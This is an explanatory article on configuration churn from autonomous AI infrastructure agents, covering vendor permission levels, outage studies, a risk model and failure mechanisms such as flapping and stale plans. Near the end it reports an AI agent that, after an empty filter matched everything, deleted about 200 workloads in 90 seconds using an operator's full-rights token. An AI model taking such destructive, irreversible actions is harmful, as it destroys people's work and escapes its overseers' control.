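# Measuring and limiting configuration churn caused by autonomous infrastructure agents

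## What configuration churn is and which agents cause it

Configuration churn is the frequency and volume of changes to a computer system over a period, including changes that someone later undoes or overwrites. Engineers and the programs that manage servers for them cause some of it. A newer cause is the infrastructure agent, an AI system that can inspect a running computer system and change it through tools. Such an agent typically responds to an alarm by reading logs and measurements, working out what probably went wrong and, if its owner allows it, making a repair. Churn can increase even when each repair looks sensible on its own.

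### A small online shop

An online lamp shop might run its software on a cluster, a group of machines that work as one pool. The software has three parts, called services, which show the catalogue, handle checkout and send emails. Customers use the production system, and the developers also keep a test copy, where mistakes can't lose orders.

Configuration means the settings that control how the shop runs. For checkout, these include the number of copies running at once (four), the memory each copy may use, a routing rule that sends one visitor in twenty to a newer version, permission to read the payments database, and a switch that turns on gift vouchers. A change is one executed write that alters the state of the production system. Raising the number of copies from four to six is a change, as is a deletion or a restart, even though a restart leaves every setting as it was. Reading a log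 does not count as a change, nor does a proposal that nobody carries out.

Much of this work needs no person and no AI. A control loop is software that repeatedly compares a system's state with a target and acts to close the gap. If one of the four checkout copies crashes, a control loop finds three where the configuration specifies four, and starts another. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running clusters, where controllers continuously bring what is running back into line with the desired state. When a new version of checkout loses orders, the developers can use a rollback to return to an earlier known configuration or software version.

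Site reliability engineering (SRE) uses software engineering to keep such systems dependable. Its practitioners set measurable reliability targets, automate repetitive maintenance and take turns answering alarms. Vendors sell infrastructure agents as "AI SREs".

### Drift, blast radius and failed changes

Configuration drift is a gap between the recorded configuration and the one actually running. If an engineer raises the checkout service's memory limit by hand and forgets to update the file that records it, that single change causes drift until somebody corrects the file. An agent that makes thirty changes in a day, all through the file, causes a lot of churn but no drift. In practice, one can lead to the other. Honeycomb (2026), which sells software for observing production systems, described how people across the company kept changing configuration that its Private Cloud team had to track.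 The team responded with automatic drift reports and an AI skill that helps sort them.

Blast radius is how much of a system, or how many of its users, one bad change can affect. One edit to the routing rule could send every shopper to a dead address, so even minimal churn can have the largest blast radius possible for the shop. Thirty edits to the timing of an internal sales report would be high churn with a small blast radius.

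A failed change is one that causes a fault or needs a repair afterwards. If an agent resizes the catalogue service twelve times in a day and nothing breaks, it has caused churn but has no failed changes, so a team that watches only the failure rate will miss the churn.

### Reaching the goal with many changes

Zhao and colleagues give an example that fits the lamp shop well. A new release of a payment service keeps objects in a cache with no size limit. Memory fills up, payment calls slow down, checkout retries them, and the extra traffic slows everything further. Restarting the service may reduce the delay for a while, but the fault remains in the release and rolling it back removes the cause.

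Suppose two agents each have the goal of keeping checkout's response time under half a second. One rolls back the release and makes no further change. The other restarts checkout every three hours, just before the delay would cross the limit. Both meet the goal all day, but the first makes one change and the second makes eight. If the second also raised the number of copies from four to six at noon and returned it to four in the evening, its gross change (the total number of changes it made) would be ten, while its net change (the difference between the configuration at the start and end of the day) would be zero.

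Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, part of the documentation for the Azure SRE Agent, gives an example in which a service's memory use has climbed to 94% over two hours. The agent finds no recent release, recalls that a restart resolved a similar problem in the past, and proposes another. Memory use falls to 42% and the agent reports the incident as resolved. Restarting may well be the right response in the middle of the night. But if the leak is still there, memory use will climb again, and the agent will then have two successful restarts on record as evidence for trying a third.

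### Why treat churn as a side effect

AI safety researchers use "side effect" to mean a consequence of an agent's actions that its goal did not call for. The eight restarts are side effects because the goal concerned response time and did not specify how many interventions the agent should make. There are plausible reasons to think the extra changes do harm, but operators should treat them as hypotheses to test.

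Changes use up reviewers' attention, because a person may have to approve each one, read the report on it, or explain it a month later. Honeycomb's *How I Came to Embrace the Code Review Bottleneck* (2026) describes a similar problem in software development, where a team facing an endless stream of AI-generated code reviews chose to embrace the bottleneck rather than reduce it. The parallel is loose because code awaiting review has not reached production. The operator of a running system could record how many minutes staff spend on each agent change and check whether they examine the fortieth proposal of the day as closely as the first.

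Changes may also obscure the cause of later faults. An engineer investigating a fault usually begins with what changed shortly before it. If checkout breaks at three o'clock, the engineer has far more possible causes to check if there were forty changes in the previous hour than if there was one. A change may also remove evidence, as when a restart clears the memory that would have shown a leak. Zhao and colleagues make the general point that operational actions alter both the state of the system and the evidence available for later decisions. When there are more changes, more of them will precede a fault by coincidence, and an agent may be more likely than a person to mistake one of these for the cause. Palcuie (2026), in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, drawing on incident work as a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates language models as superhuman at observing logs but finds that they struggle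 to separate causation from correlation.

However, a good log narrows the search for a fault's cause. Microsoft's agent records what triggered each action, exactly what it did and whether it worked. Researchers could test how much churn affects diagnosis by planting the same fault in a system with few configuration changes and in one with many, then comparing how long each diagnosis takes.

Each change also exposes the system to a new chance of failure. Outage studies trace many failures to changes, and even minor ones can do damage out of sight: among the discoveries in Honeycomb's *A Month of Goal Agents & Findings in Production* (2026) is a change to telemetry, the data a system emits about itself, that broke a trigger, Honeycomb's term for an alert rule. A simple model shows how small risks add up. If every change had the same independent probability *p* of causing a fault, the probability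 of at least one fault in *n* changes would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1%, a single rollback carries a 1% risk. Eight restarts a day for a week make 56 changes, with a cumulative risk of about 43%.

These assumptions favor the argument, though. The fiftieth restart of a familiar service is probably much safer than the first day of an untried release, and several small changes may be safer than one large one. Leaving checkout broken also does harm, and an agent that avoids churn by making no changes may be useless.

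### What infrastructure agents do in late 2026

How much churn an agent can cause depends first on what its owner lets it do. The levels below describe permissions for a task, and the same product may work at different levels in different places.

| Level | What the agent may do | When the shop's checkout slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Investigates | Read logs, measurements and settings | Reports that the latest release leaks memory |
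| Proposes changes | Also draft a specific change for others to carry out | Drafts a return to the previous release; a developer accepts it and the usual deployment software applies it |
| Executes with approval | Also run the change itself once a person agrees | Asks to roll back, and does so on a click |
| Executes alone | Run the change and report afterwards | Rolls back, then tells the team |

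An agent that only investigates causes no churn directly, but one that proposes changes can cause a lot. If staff accept forty of its proposals, the result is forty changes, regardless of who applies them.

Most systems in the research literature do not make changes themselves. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models, found in a search that closed in August 2026, and graded them by the authority each had actually exercised in evaluation. Fourteen were copilots, which give advice that a human judges and executes. Six were read-only investigators. The other two could make changes, within tight restrictions. One was evaluated in a user study and the other on interactive testbeds. Neither had a controlled comparison in production that measured recovery and adverse effects, so the survey is of little help in estimating how much an agent with write access changes when left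 running.

Honeycomb's agents are an example of agents that investigate. Honeycomb (2026) announced them on 3 November as agents that work toward goals a team defines and "act only within set limits". On 1 December Honeycomb (2026) made them generally available, with a link from every finding to its source. The findings the company published from its own use were the broken trigger, a gradual rise in response times and some savings on AI costs, all of which are things to report to a person.

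Agents often propose changes through pull requests, which are suggested edits to shared files that a colleague reviews before they take effect. In a walkthrough from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, a coding agent receives a repair plan, edits the file that describes the infrastructure and opens a pull request. The deployment software makes the change only after a developer approves it. LegalZoom, an online legal services company, runs an incident agent that can also open draft pull requests. Another of its agents posts a proposed change to a chat thread with buttons to approve or reject it, and the software behind it re-reads the current record before writing, in case it has changed in the meantime.

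AWS's infrastructure agent moved from investigating to carrying out operations within a year. AWS released DevOps Agent as a preview on 2 December 2025 and made it generally available on 31 March 2026. In June, according to AWS, its tools still could not alter resources, except to open tickets and support cases. AWS added "directed actions" on 25 August, according to its *What's new* log, with those that create or modify resources off by default. The agent, now called AWS Ops Agent, proposes the exact operation, the target and the steps for undoing it, and AWS promises that nothing runs until a person approves.

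In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) had an agent attempt repairs on two deliberately broken networks. In one, the repair required a new firewall rule, which the agent could not add because the operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions. In the other, the agent asked for permission to add a missing network route and added it after a click, and the application recovered. According to the AWS guide that Takayama quotes, the agent's temporary credentials allow only the operation just approved, and deletions are not allowed even when the operator has agreed to them.

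Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can run any Azure command its permissions allow, except deletions and commands that touch stored secrets. In Review mode, it waits for approval before changing infrastructure; in Autonomous mode, it acts and then reports. In March 2026, Microsoft's *Run modes* listed Review as the default for incident response plans and described an agent-wide setting that capped what any plan could do. By October, Microsoft's *Run Modes* listed Autonomous as the default for those plans, and the agent-wide setting applied only to plans without a mode of their own. Microsoft still recommends Review for production incidents, so operators must change the default to follow that advice. As a safeguard, a new agent can only read until its owner grants it permission to write.

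Vendors are also starting to advertise how fast their agents work. In *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, Stevens (2026) reports that the president of NeuBird AI claims its agent can help roll out security patches autonomously, under customers' policies and approvals, in seconds, when one large company used to need a week. The president was describing the company's own product at a trade show, and the claim doesn't establish how many patches such an agent would apply in a month.

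### The Kiro triage agent

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) gives a more detailed account of an agent used by the team that runs the service behind Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool. The agent has completed thousands of runs. When an alarm opens a ticket, a dispatcher program starts a separate agent session for it. The agent looks up the relevant playbook among 107, queries logs, tests competing explanations and posts a diagnosis to the ticket with links to the supporting queries. In one case, the agent produced a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and the engineer on call read it and decided what to do.

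Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls. This is good evidence that triage is mainly gathering information, and it helps explain why a team can delegate triage without giving the agent control of the infrastructure. But the percentage is a poor measure of churn, because an agent that makes a thousand calls would still make 31 that are not reads, and the figure does not distinguish a note on a ticket from a write to production.

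The team still restricts what the agent can do. The agent has read-only access to AWS accounts by default, and requests for administrator access fail. Only humans may resolve a ticket or change its severity. The agent has begun to draft repairs, including new alarm thresholds, but a person must review each one.

One safeguard directly limits the number of writes. Several sessions may investigate the same incident at once, and each could reasonably conclude that it should alert the team responsible for the faulty component. The sessions therefore share a tracker that accepts only the first such escalation. In Somarouthu's example, ten agents observe one incident and file one ticket with the other team instead of ten.

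## What outage studies show about the number of changes

Limiting the number of changes an agent makes improves reliability only if extra changes bring extra failures. Outage studies suggest that they often do. The studies also suggest that the risk of a change depends heavily on its type and on how well someone checks it, so the same number of changes may be harmless in one system and harmful in another.

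### What the 70% figure leaves out

Google's engineers wrote in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) that roughly 70% of outages are due to changes in a live system. The figure is a share of outages. It answers the question of how likely it is, given an outage, that a change caused it. An operator deciding whether to let an agent make one more change needs to know the reverse, which is how likely an outage is, given a change. That calculation requires a count of all the changes that did no harm:

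chance of an outage per change = outages caused by changes ÷ all changes

Suppose two companies each have ten outages in a month, and changes caused seven of them. Both companies would report that changes caused 70% of their outages. But if the first company made 70 changes that month and the second made 70,000, then one change in ten caused an outage at the first company, compared with one in ten thousand at the second.

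The share of outages caused by changes can also rise while changes stay as safe as before. If one of these companies buys better hardware and its outages from other causes fall from three to one, changes account for seven of its eight outages, or 88%.

### Why other studies report smaller shares

*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh et al., 2022) traced 39.5% of the high-severity incidents it studied at Microsoft Teams to bugs in code or configuration. These incidents overlap only partly with those caused by changes. The paper counts deployment problems separately, although Google would presumably count a botched deployment as a change. On the other hand, a bug can go unnoticed for a year until a surge in traffic exposes it, so some of the 39.5% may have involved no recent change.

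In *Incidents* (2019), Subbu Allamaraju reviewed several hundred production incidents at one company and found that changes triggered about a third of the total impact on customers. Software deployments accounted for about half of that third. Allamaraju defined changes broadly, including traffic routing and experiments on users. The third is a share of impact, so one long outage can outweigh dozens of short ones.

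A few months earlier, Allamaraju had examined just over 100 critical incidents in one part of the business and attributed more than two-thirds of them to changes. The question for each incident was only whether a change had come before it. The company made a few thousand changes every working day, so almost every incident came shortly after some change, and the answer depends on how recent and relevant the change had to be. The two samples also covered different systems, and the smaller one counted incidents without weighting them by impact, so the wording of the question may explain only part of the gap.

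Configuration drift complicates the count further. Allamaraju put it in a separate category, which accounted for about a fifth of the impact. In one incident, a network switch's configuration had drifted away from its partner's. When the partner failed months later, the drifted switch could not take over. If a manual edit caused the drift, then a much earlier change contributed to the outage. Counting all drift as change would raise the share of the impact attributed to changes to over half. More than 40% of the incidents ended by themselves while engineers were still investigating, and nobody knows how many of those began with a change. Investigators must also decide whether to count writes by automated systems as changes, such as the update to address records behind the AWS outage of October 2025.

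Allamaraju also mentions anecdotal evidence that incidents are rarer on long weekends and holidays, when engineers make fewer changes. This is closer to what an operator needs because it compares periods with many changes to periods with few. But holidays also affect how many customers use a system and how many staff are around to notice a fault.

### Comparing busy networks with quiet ones

*Management Plane Analytics* (Gember-Jacobson, Wu and colleagues, 2015) made that comparison much more carefully, studying more than 850 computer networks belonging to one large online service provider over 17 months from August 2013. Each network was a group of devices, such as switches and firewalls, that connected either the machines behind a web service or other networks. The provider recommended the same practices for all of them, but the number of change events per month ranged from 3 at the tenth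 percentile to 34 at the ninetieth.

The researchers also asked 51 network operators how much various practices affect network health. They recruited 45 of them through the mailing list of NANOG, a North American association of network operators, four from their own campus and two from the provider. The operators clearly agreed about only one practice, the number of change events, which most thought had a high impact. On others, such as network size, about as many operators expected a low impact as a high one.

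Nobody had logged these practices directly, so the researchers reconstructed them from other records. The provider's software saved a copy of a device's configuration whenever the device reported an update. The researchers counted a change when two successive copies differed in at least one block of settings. They grouped changes on different devices in the same network into one change event if the changes came within five minutes of each other, because operators said they complete most related changes in that time. They measured network health by counting trouble tickets, which open when an alarm goes off or a user reports a problem. They excluded tickets for planned maintenance because that work can both open a ticket and alter settings, which would create a misleading link between changes and poor health.

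A large network would have more changes and more tickets than a small one even if changes were harmless, because it has more to change and more that can break. To account for this, the researchers treated each network in each month as one case, which gave them about 11,000 cases, and measured 28 practices in each. They sorted the cases into five bins by number of change events and compared neighboring bins. Pairing each busier case with a quieter one that was identical in the other 27 practices would have been ideal, but it produced at most 17 pairs.

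The researchers instead estimated each case's propensity score, which is the probability that it belongs in the busier bin given its other practices. They paired each busier case with the quieter case whose score was closest, then counted which case in each pair had more tickets. Based on the 27 practices alone, two cases with the same score were equally likely to be the busy one, so the comparison imitates an experiment that randomly assigns some networks more changes.

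| Bins compared (bin 1 has the fewest change events) | Busier case had more tickets | No difference | Busier case had fewer tickets | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 830 | 350 | 562 | 6.8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 2 and 3 | 302 | 61 | 251 | 0.033 |
| 3 and 4 | 160 | 25 | 110 | 0.0028 |
| 4 and 5 | 343 | 38 | 282 | 0.016 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if busier cases were just as likely to have fewer tickets as more. The researchers set a strict threshold of 0.001, which only the comparison between the two quietest bins met. The other three comparisons differ in the same direction. Gember-Jacobson and colleagues think they had too few cases to confirm the effect at higher numbers of changes, though they acknowledge that additional changes may stop adding tickets beyond a certain point.

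The average number of devices changed per event followed a similar pattern. It was significantly linked to tickets between the two lowest bins, but the comparisons between higher bins were either inconclusive or too poorly matched to use. Merging many small changes into a few large ones to reduce churn lowers the number of events but may raise the number of devices changed in each. The researchers suggest their model could help operators explore that trade-off, but they did not test it by merging changes on real networks.

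This is the best evidence here that the number of changes matters in itself, but it has several weaknesses. The table shows how often the busier case did worse but not by how much, so it gives no risk per change. The significance test treats the pairs as independent, although the same quiet case could serve in several pairs and the same network could appear in many months. Some failures may also cause changes. If a device fails, a ticket opens, and an operator may edit several settings to repair it, so changes and tickets would rise together in that month. Matching on other practices does not rule this out. The researchers call their causal findings "highly-likely" rather than guaranteed.

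The kind of change also mattered. The share of events that included edits to access control lists, the rules that decide which traffic may pass, had a significant link with tickets when that share was low, although most operators thought such edits had little impact. Operators worried more about changes to middleboxes, a category that includes firewalls and load balancers, but these ranked only 23rd of the 28 practices by strength of association with tickets, perhaps because most were simple adjustments to the list of servers behind a load balancer. An agent that edits a load balancer's server list fifty times a day may therefore pose less risk than one that rewrites access rules twice.

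The share of changes made by scripts was not among the ten practices most closely associated with tickets. This is weak evidence about AI agents, since a script typically repeats steps that a person chose in advance.

### Teams that deploy often and stay stable

Many software engineers believe that frequent change makes systems more stable. Much of their evidence comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research program at Google Cloud that surveys people who build and run software. DORA asks about deployments (releases of software to production), so it would miss many of the restarts and small adjustments an infrastructure agent makes.

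In the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), Gene Kim, who worked on the early surveys, recalls when deployments were so risky that companies made them only once a year. By 2013, the surveys suggested that reliability required much smaller and far more frequent deployments. Kim also says that Amazon reached 136,000 deployments a day in 2015.

DORA measures throughput by how often a team deploys, how long a finished change takes to reach production, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed deployment. It measures instability by the change fail rate, which is the share of deployments that need immediate repair, and the rework rate, which is the share that are unplanned and made in response to an incident.

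DORA sorted the nearly 5,000 respondents to its 2025 survey into seven groups by their results. Two groups, together about 40% of respondents, combined high throughput with low instability. Another 10% did badly on both. DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth.

The fast, stable teams show that frequent deployment doesn't always make a system unstable, but they don't show that a slow team would become more stable if it deployed more often. A team with excellent automated tests can deploy every hour because its changes rarely fail, while a team whose releases keep breaking may slow down out of caution. Either would produce the pattern DORA found, even if frequency had no effect. DORA also found a group, made up of 15% of respondents, that delivered stable software slowly.

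DORA's measures of instability are also percentages, and a percentage can fall while the number of failures rises. A team that makes 20 deployments a month, of which 10% fail, has two failures. If it moves to 200 deployments and 4% fail, it has eight. The team looks more stable by DORA's measure, but its customers experience four times as many failures. Gember-Jacobson and colleagues counted tickets per month, so their results and DORA's can both be right.

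About 38% of respondents also said that more than 16% of their changes caused a failure that needed repair, while 8.5% put the figure at 2% or less. A larger share, 47%, said that rework, meaning unplanned fixes, made up more than 16% of their deployments.

Rework adds to churn. If a share *r* of all deployments is rework, a team makes 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) deployments for every planned one. At a rework rate of 16%, 100 planned deployments become 119.

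### AI use, throughput and instability

DORA's findings on AI are mostly about tools that help people write code. In the 2025 survey, 90% of respondents used AI at work, but 61% never used it in an "agent mode" that works largely unsupervised. The results therefore apply to infrastructure agents only by analogy.

In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. In 2025, the association with throughput turned positive, but AI use was still associated with higher instability. The industry analyst firm RedMonk (2025) also highlighted this contrast. The instability measure combines failed changes with rework, so these results do not show which of the two AI use affects more.

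DORA tested whether instability matters less when a team can fix faults quickly with AI. It found no evidence that the link between instability and bad outcomes was weaker among people who used AI more. Instability still went with worse product performance and more burnout.

Google Cloud (2025) wrote in its summary of the report that without strong automated testing, version control and fast feedback, "an increase in change volume leads to instability". This explanation is plausible, and it should worry anyone running an infrastructure agent, but the survey doesn't separate its effect from other causes. If AI only led teams to make more changes of the same quality, with the same checks, the percentages that DORA measures would stay flat. For them to rise, failures must grow faster than deployments. Perhaps the extra volume overwhelms reviewers, as Google Cloud's explanation would suggest.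 AI-written changes might also be larger or worse, which would raise the failure rate even if teams made fewer changes.

DORA's executive summary says that AI adoption "improves" throughput and "increases" instability, but a note explains that DORA now prefers to speak of comparisons between respondents, because it doesn't want to give false assurance that it understands the underlying causes. Each respondent also reports both their AI use and their results, so an enthusiastic respondent may give generous answers about both. Surveys like this can show which combinations are common, disprove claims that something always happens, and suggest experiments, but an operator can't use them to predict how many more failures to expect from ten more changes a day.

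Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget (2025) that he was not surprised to see throughput improve before instability falls. Some later data on software builds fits that prediction. CircleCI, which sells software build and testing tools, analyzed more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports that success rates on the main branch, the shared version of the code, had recovered from a five-year low and that teams fixed broken main branches sooner. However, these runs mostly test software before it reaches users, so they provide little evidence about failures in production.

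DORA published a report on the financial return from AI in May 2026. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) summarizes its message as saying that AI without engineering excellence scales up a company's existing problems. That agrees with the 2025 report, which calls AI an amplifier, but it doesn't establish whether the volume of changes or their quality causes the problems.

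### How much configuration changed before AI agents

Large companies were changing configuration very often long before AI agents arrived. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) reports that thousands of engineers updated the configuration of Facebook's site thousands of times a day. Engineers used configuration to release new features gradually, run experiments, decide which alarms to raise and start automatic repairs such as rebooting a server. Automated tools also changed it regularly to move traffic between regions.

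At that volume, even a small chance of failure is too high. A company that makes 3,000 changes a day, each with a 1% chance of causing a fault, should expect 30 faults a day. Facebook therefore put each change through several checks. Software rejected settings that broke fixed rules, and a colleague reviewed the change as if it were code. Changes that affected the main products also went through automated tests. The last check was a canary test, which took about ten minutes. It applied the change to a small number of servers and compared their health with the rest before going further. An approved change could then reach hundreds of thousands of servers within seconds, so any mistake that got past the checks could spread just as quickly.

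Meta (formerly Facebook) later described an even higher rate. In @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, a Meta engineer writes that people and automation together make "multiple sets of changes per second at peak". Because this is a peak rate, multiplying it by the seconds in a day would overstate the total. Guo, Demetriou and colleagues describe a separate system through which Meta's developers also change the configuration of mobile apps on billions of devices, often thousands of times a day.

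Large problems caused by configuration changes had also become more frequent at Meta, which responded by doubling the number of services protected by automatic canary tests. According to @Scale, the proportion of large issues triggered by configuration changes then trended downward. This suggests that a company can make changes safer without making fewer of them. But the evidence is again a share of incidents, without counts of changes or failures, and Meta strengthened other protections at around the same time. The engineer also points out that stopping all changes would prevent every failure of this kind, but would leave developers unable to use configuration to repair other problems.

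An agent that makes forty changes a day would barely affect Meta's totals, which include thousands of changes a day, but it could still make most of the changes to a single small service. If the agent's changes bypassed the canary tests, a good safety record for Meta's other changes would not be evidence that the agent's were safe.

### Number, chance and cost

The findings on both sides fit together once the number of changes is only one part of a calculation:

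expected harm = number of changes × chance of failure per change × average cost of a failure

Gember-Jacobson and colleagues compared cases that were as similar as possible except in the number of changes, and found more tickets where there were more changes. Many of DORA's fast teams probably have a lower chance of failure per change because they test well, and less damage per failure because they recover quickly. Facebook's checks reduce the chance of failure, and a canary test also limits the damage by keeping a bad change on a few servers. The damage per failure can matter more than the other factors, as it did when single changes caused widespread outages at Cloudflare. When an agent makes different kinds of changes, an operator should estimate the expected damage from each kind and add up the results.

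The lamp shop can also use the formula to decide whether to split a large change. Suppose it has ten edits to make to its checkout service, each with an independent 1% chance of containing a fault. If the shop releases them all together, the chance of a failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If it releases them one at a time, it should expect 0.1 failures in total, so splitting this change barely affects the expected number of failures.

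Splitting a release can shorten the time it takes to recover from a failure. After a release of ten edits, an engineer has ten possible causes to investigate and may have to undo nine good edits to remove a bad one. If recovery takes 60 minutes after the large release and 15 minutes after a single edit, the expected time with a broken checkout is 5.7 minutes for the large release and 1.5 minutes for the ten small ones.

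But every release carries some risk, whatever it contains. For example, a restart may drop customers' connections, or the deployment tool may stop halfway. Ten releases run that risk ten times. The table adds this risk to the same example and keeps the repair times at 60 and 15 minutes.

| Risk from the act of releasing | One release of ten edits: expected minutes broken | Ten releases of one edit: expected minutes broken |
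|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| 4.5% | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 10% | 11.2 | 16.4 |

With these numbers, small releases are better as long as the release process itself has less than about a 4.5% chance of going wrong. A team with a reliable deployment system should therefore split its changes, while one that copies files by hand might do better to release them together. Splitting is also less attractive if each release takes up a reviewer's time, which the table doesn't include.

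An agent's surplus changes add to the total work, unlike the smaller changes made by splitting a release. The agent described earlier restarted a leaking checkout service eight times a day, or 56 times a week. If each restart has a 0.2% chance of causing a 10-minute failure, a week of restarts has an expected harm of 56 × 0.002 × 10, or about 1.1 minutes. If rolling back the faulty release has a 1% chance of causing a 30-minute failure, its expected harm is 0.3 minutes. The week of restarts therefore has almost four times the expected harm of the rollback, even though each restart is much safer.

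A single restart that prevents 20 minutes of slow checkout is well worth an expected harm of 0.02 minutes. The operator should compare the ways of getting the same result, including waiting, and count the changes each would require.

The chance that a change causes a fault may also depend on the number of changes. If a reviewer examines ten proposals a day carefully but forty a day carelessly, that chance might rise from 0.5% to 1%. Four times as many changes would then cause eight times as many faults, or 0.4 a day instead of 0.05. The chance could also fall as changes become more frequent, if practice exposes weaknesses in the deployment system and engineers fix them.

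Operators can estimate these chances from their own records if they log harmless changes as well as harmful ones. Even if an agent has made *n* similar, independent changes without a fault, the true chance of a fault per change could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 fault-free restarts, that upper limit is 1%, which at 56 restarts a week would mean a fault roughly every two weeks.

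## How automated systems come to make too many changes

Most of the ways an agent can make too many changes are older than AI. An ordinary control loop can make hundreds of changes in a few minutes even when the machines it manages are healthy. The five mechanisms below leave different traces in a change log, which records each change's time, its target and the account that made it. An operator who knows these traces can often tell which mechanism is responsible.

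### Flapping

Flapping is the repeated switching of a setting or component between two states. It happens when a control loop acts on every new measurement and the measured value keeps crossing the threshold for action.

Suppose the lamp shop has a load balancer, which shares shoppers among the four copies of the checkout service. Every 30 seconds a health check sends each copy a test request. The load balancer stops using a copy that fails the check, and starts using it again once it passes. A copy whose response time hovers around the limit will fail some checks and pass others, and the load balancer will keep removing and restoring it. If each check fails with independent probability *q*, two successive results differ with probability

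2*q*(1 − *q*)

With 120 checks an hour and a 10% chance of failing each one, a single copy causes about 22 changes an hour. Each change can also cause others. When the load balancer removes one of the four copies, the other three each receive a third more traffic, which may slow them enough to fail their own checks.

This happened on a large scale during the AWS outage of 20 October 2025, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. An earlier fault had left a backlog in the software that sends network settings to newly launched servers. The health-check system put some of these servers into service before their settings arrived, so checks on working equipment alternately failed and passed. After each failure, the automation removed load-balancer nodes and the servers behind them from DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, then restored them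 when the next check passed.

The alternating results increased the load on the health-check system until its checks ran late. The delays triggered automatic failovers, which direct traffic away from an entire availability zone (a separate group of data centers within a region). This took working capacity out of service, and applications had connection errors if the remaining capacity could not carry their traffic. From 7:04 a.m. Pacific time, other automation reacted to the same failed checks by terminating some of the servers behind Lambda, AWS's service for running short programs, while AWS was still having trouble launching replacements.

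AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. At 9:36, engineers switched off the automatic failovers, which brought all the healthy nodes back and ended the connection errors. AWS has since said it will limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover.

In a change log, flapping appears as alternating "remove" and "add" entries for the same component, often one check interval apart. Gross change rises while net change stays near zero. If many components start flapping at the same time, the most likely cause is something they share, such as the health checker or the network.

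### Stale plans and competing writers

The outage had begun late the previous evening with a different fault, in the automation that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, an AWS database service. A program called the DNS Planner regularly produced plans listing which load balancers should receive traffic, and in what proportions. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, applied those plans. Each copy ran independently in its own availability zone so that losing one zone would not stop the updates.

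Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the last plan applied. It then updated DynamoDB's addresses one by one, retrying any that another Enactor was updating. On 19 October, one Enactor ran unusually slowly. The table shows how this affected DynamoDB's main address in the region. The plan numbers are invented.

| Step | Enactor A | Enactor B | Plan in force |
|---|---|---|---|
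| 1 | Confirms that plan 110 is newer than plan 109 and starts work | Has not started | 109 |
| 2 | Is still retrying other addresses | Applies plan 145 to every address | 145 |
| 3 | Reaches the main address and writes plan 110 over plan 145 | Starts deleting old plans | 110 |
| 4 | Continues | Deletes plan 110 because it is many versions old | None |

Deleting the active plan removed every network address behind DynamoDB's main name, so programs that looked it up could not connect. It also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan. Engineers had to intervene by hand and restored the DNS information at 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the failure began.

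Enactor A's check was correct at step 1, when plan 110 was newer than the plan in force. By step 3, the result was out of date, and nothing made the Enactor check again. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The Enactors wrote each plan as a transaction, an update that takes effect completely or not at all. This prevented mixtures of two plans, but it could not stop an old plan from replacing a new one. Including the comparison in the write would have been safer, because the DNS service would then have replaced the current plan only if it was older than the incoming one. The clean-up process could also have refused to delete a plan in use.

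AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the fault before restarting them. Gergely points out in *What caused the large AWS outage?* that the company did not explain why one Enactor was so slow or whether the same race condition had happened before.

Frequent planning may have made the damage worse. The Planner kept producing new plans while Enactor A was delayed, and the clean-up process deleted only plans that were far out of date. With fewer new plans, plan 110 might have been recent enough to avoid deletion. DynamoDB would then have been left with old addresses, but many of them would probably still have worked.

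An infrastructure agent can make the same mistake whenever time passes between its investigation and its change. If it reads the lamp shop's settings at 2:00 and a developer approves its proposal at 2:40, someone else may have repaired the fault in the meantime. Human approval reduces some risks but lengthens the period in which a plan can become outdated. Re-reading the record just before writing, as LegalZoom does, shortens that period to almost nothing, but only a write operation that itself checks whether the record has changed eliminates it.

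A stale plan shows up in a change log as a version number that goes backwards, usually because two accounts are writing to the same setting. However, many logs record only when each write happened, so a stale plan that was written last appears to be the most recent. To find the error, an operator also needs to know which version each writer had read, and when.

### Selection errors

Automation that acts on many things at once needs a way to select them, and often uses a filter, which is a set of conditions *F* that a target must meet:

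selected targets = every *x* that meets all the conditions in *F*

A filter selects every program that meets all its conditions. If the conditions are "belongs to the test team" and "idle for a week", it may select only a few. Removing a condition usually selects more, and a filter with no conditions selects everything, whereas an empty list of names selects nothing. An automated system that treats an empty filter like an empty list can therefore act on the whole system when a value is missing.

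Malhotra (2026), who works on Anthropic's systems for testing and merging code, describes in *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* how an AI agent deleted too many workloads (running jobs and programs) during a cleanup. The agent had listed the workloads it classified as unneeded and prepared to delete them. One step of its procedure then returned an empty value, which removed the filter, so the selection matched every workload. The agent deleted about 200 in 90 seconds, affecting the work of roughly 20 engineers. Some were long-running jobs for training AI models, and a few of these may not have saved their progress, so nobody knows exactly how much work was lost.

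At that speed, the agent deleted more than two workloads a second. Someone who noticed after 30 seconds and stopped it immediately would have saved about 133 of them, but 30 seconds is a very fast reaction to a problem nobody expected. The agent also stayed within its permissions, because it was using its human operator's access token, which carried all of that person's rights.

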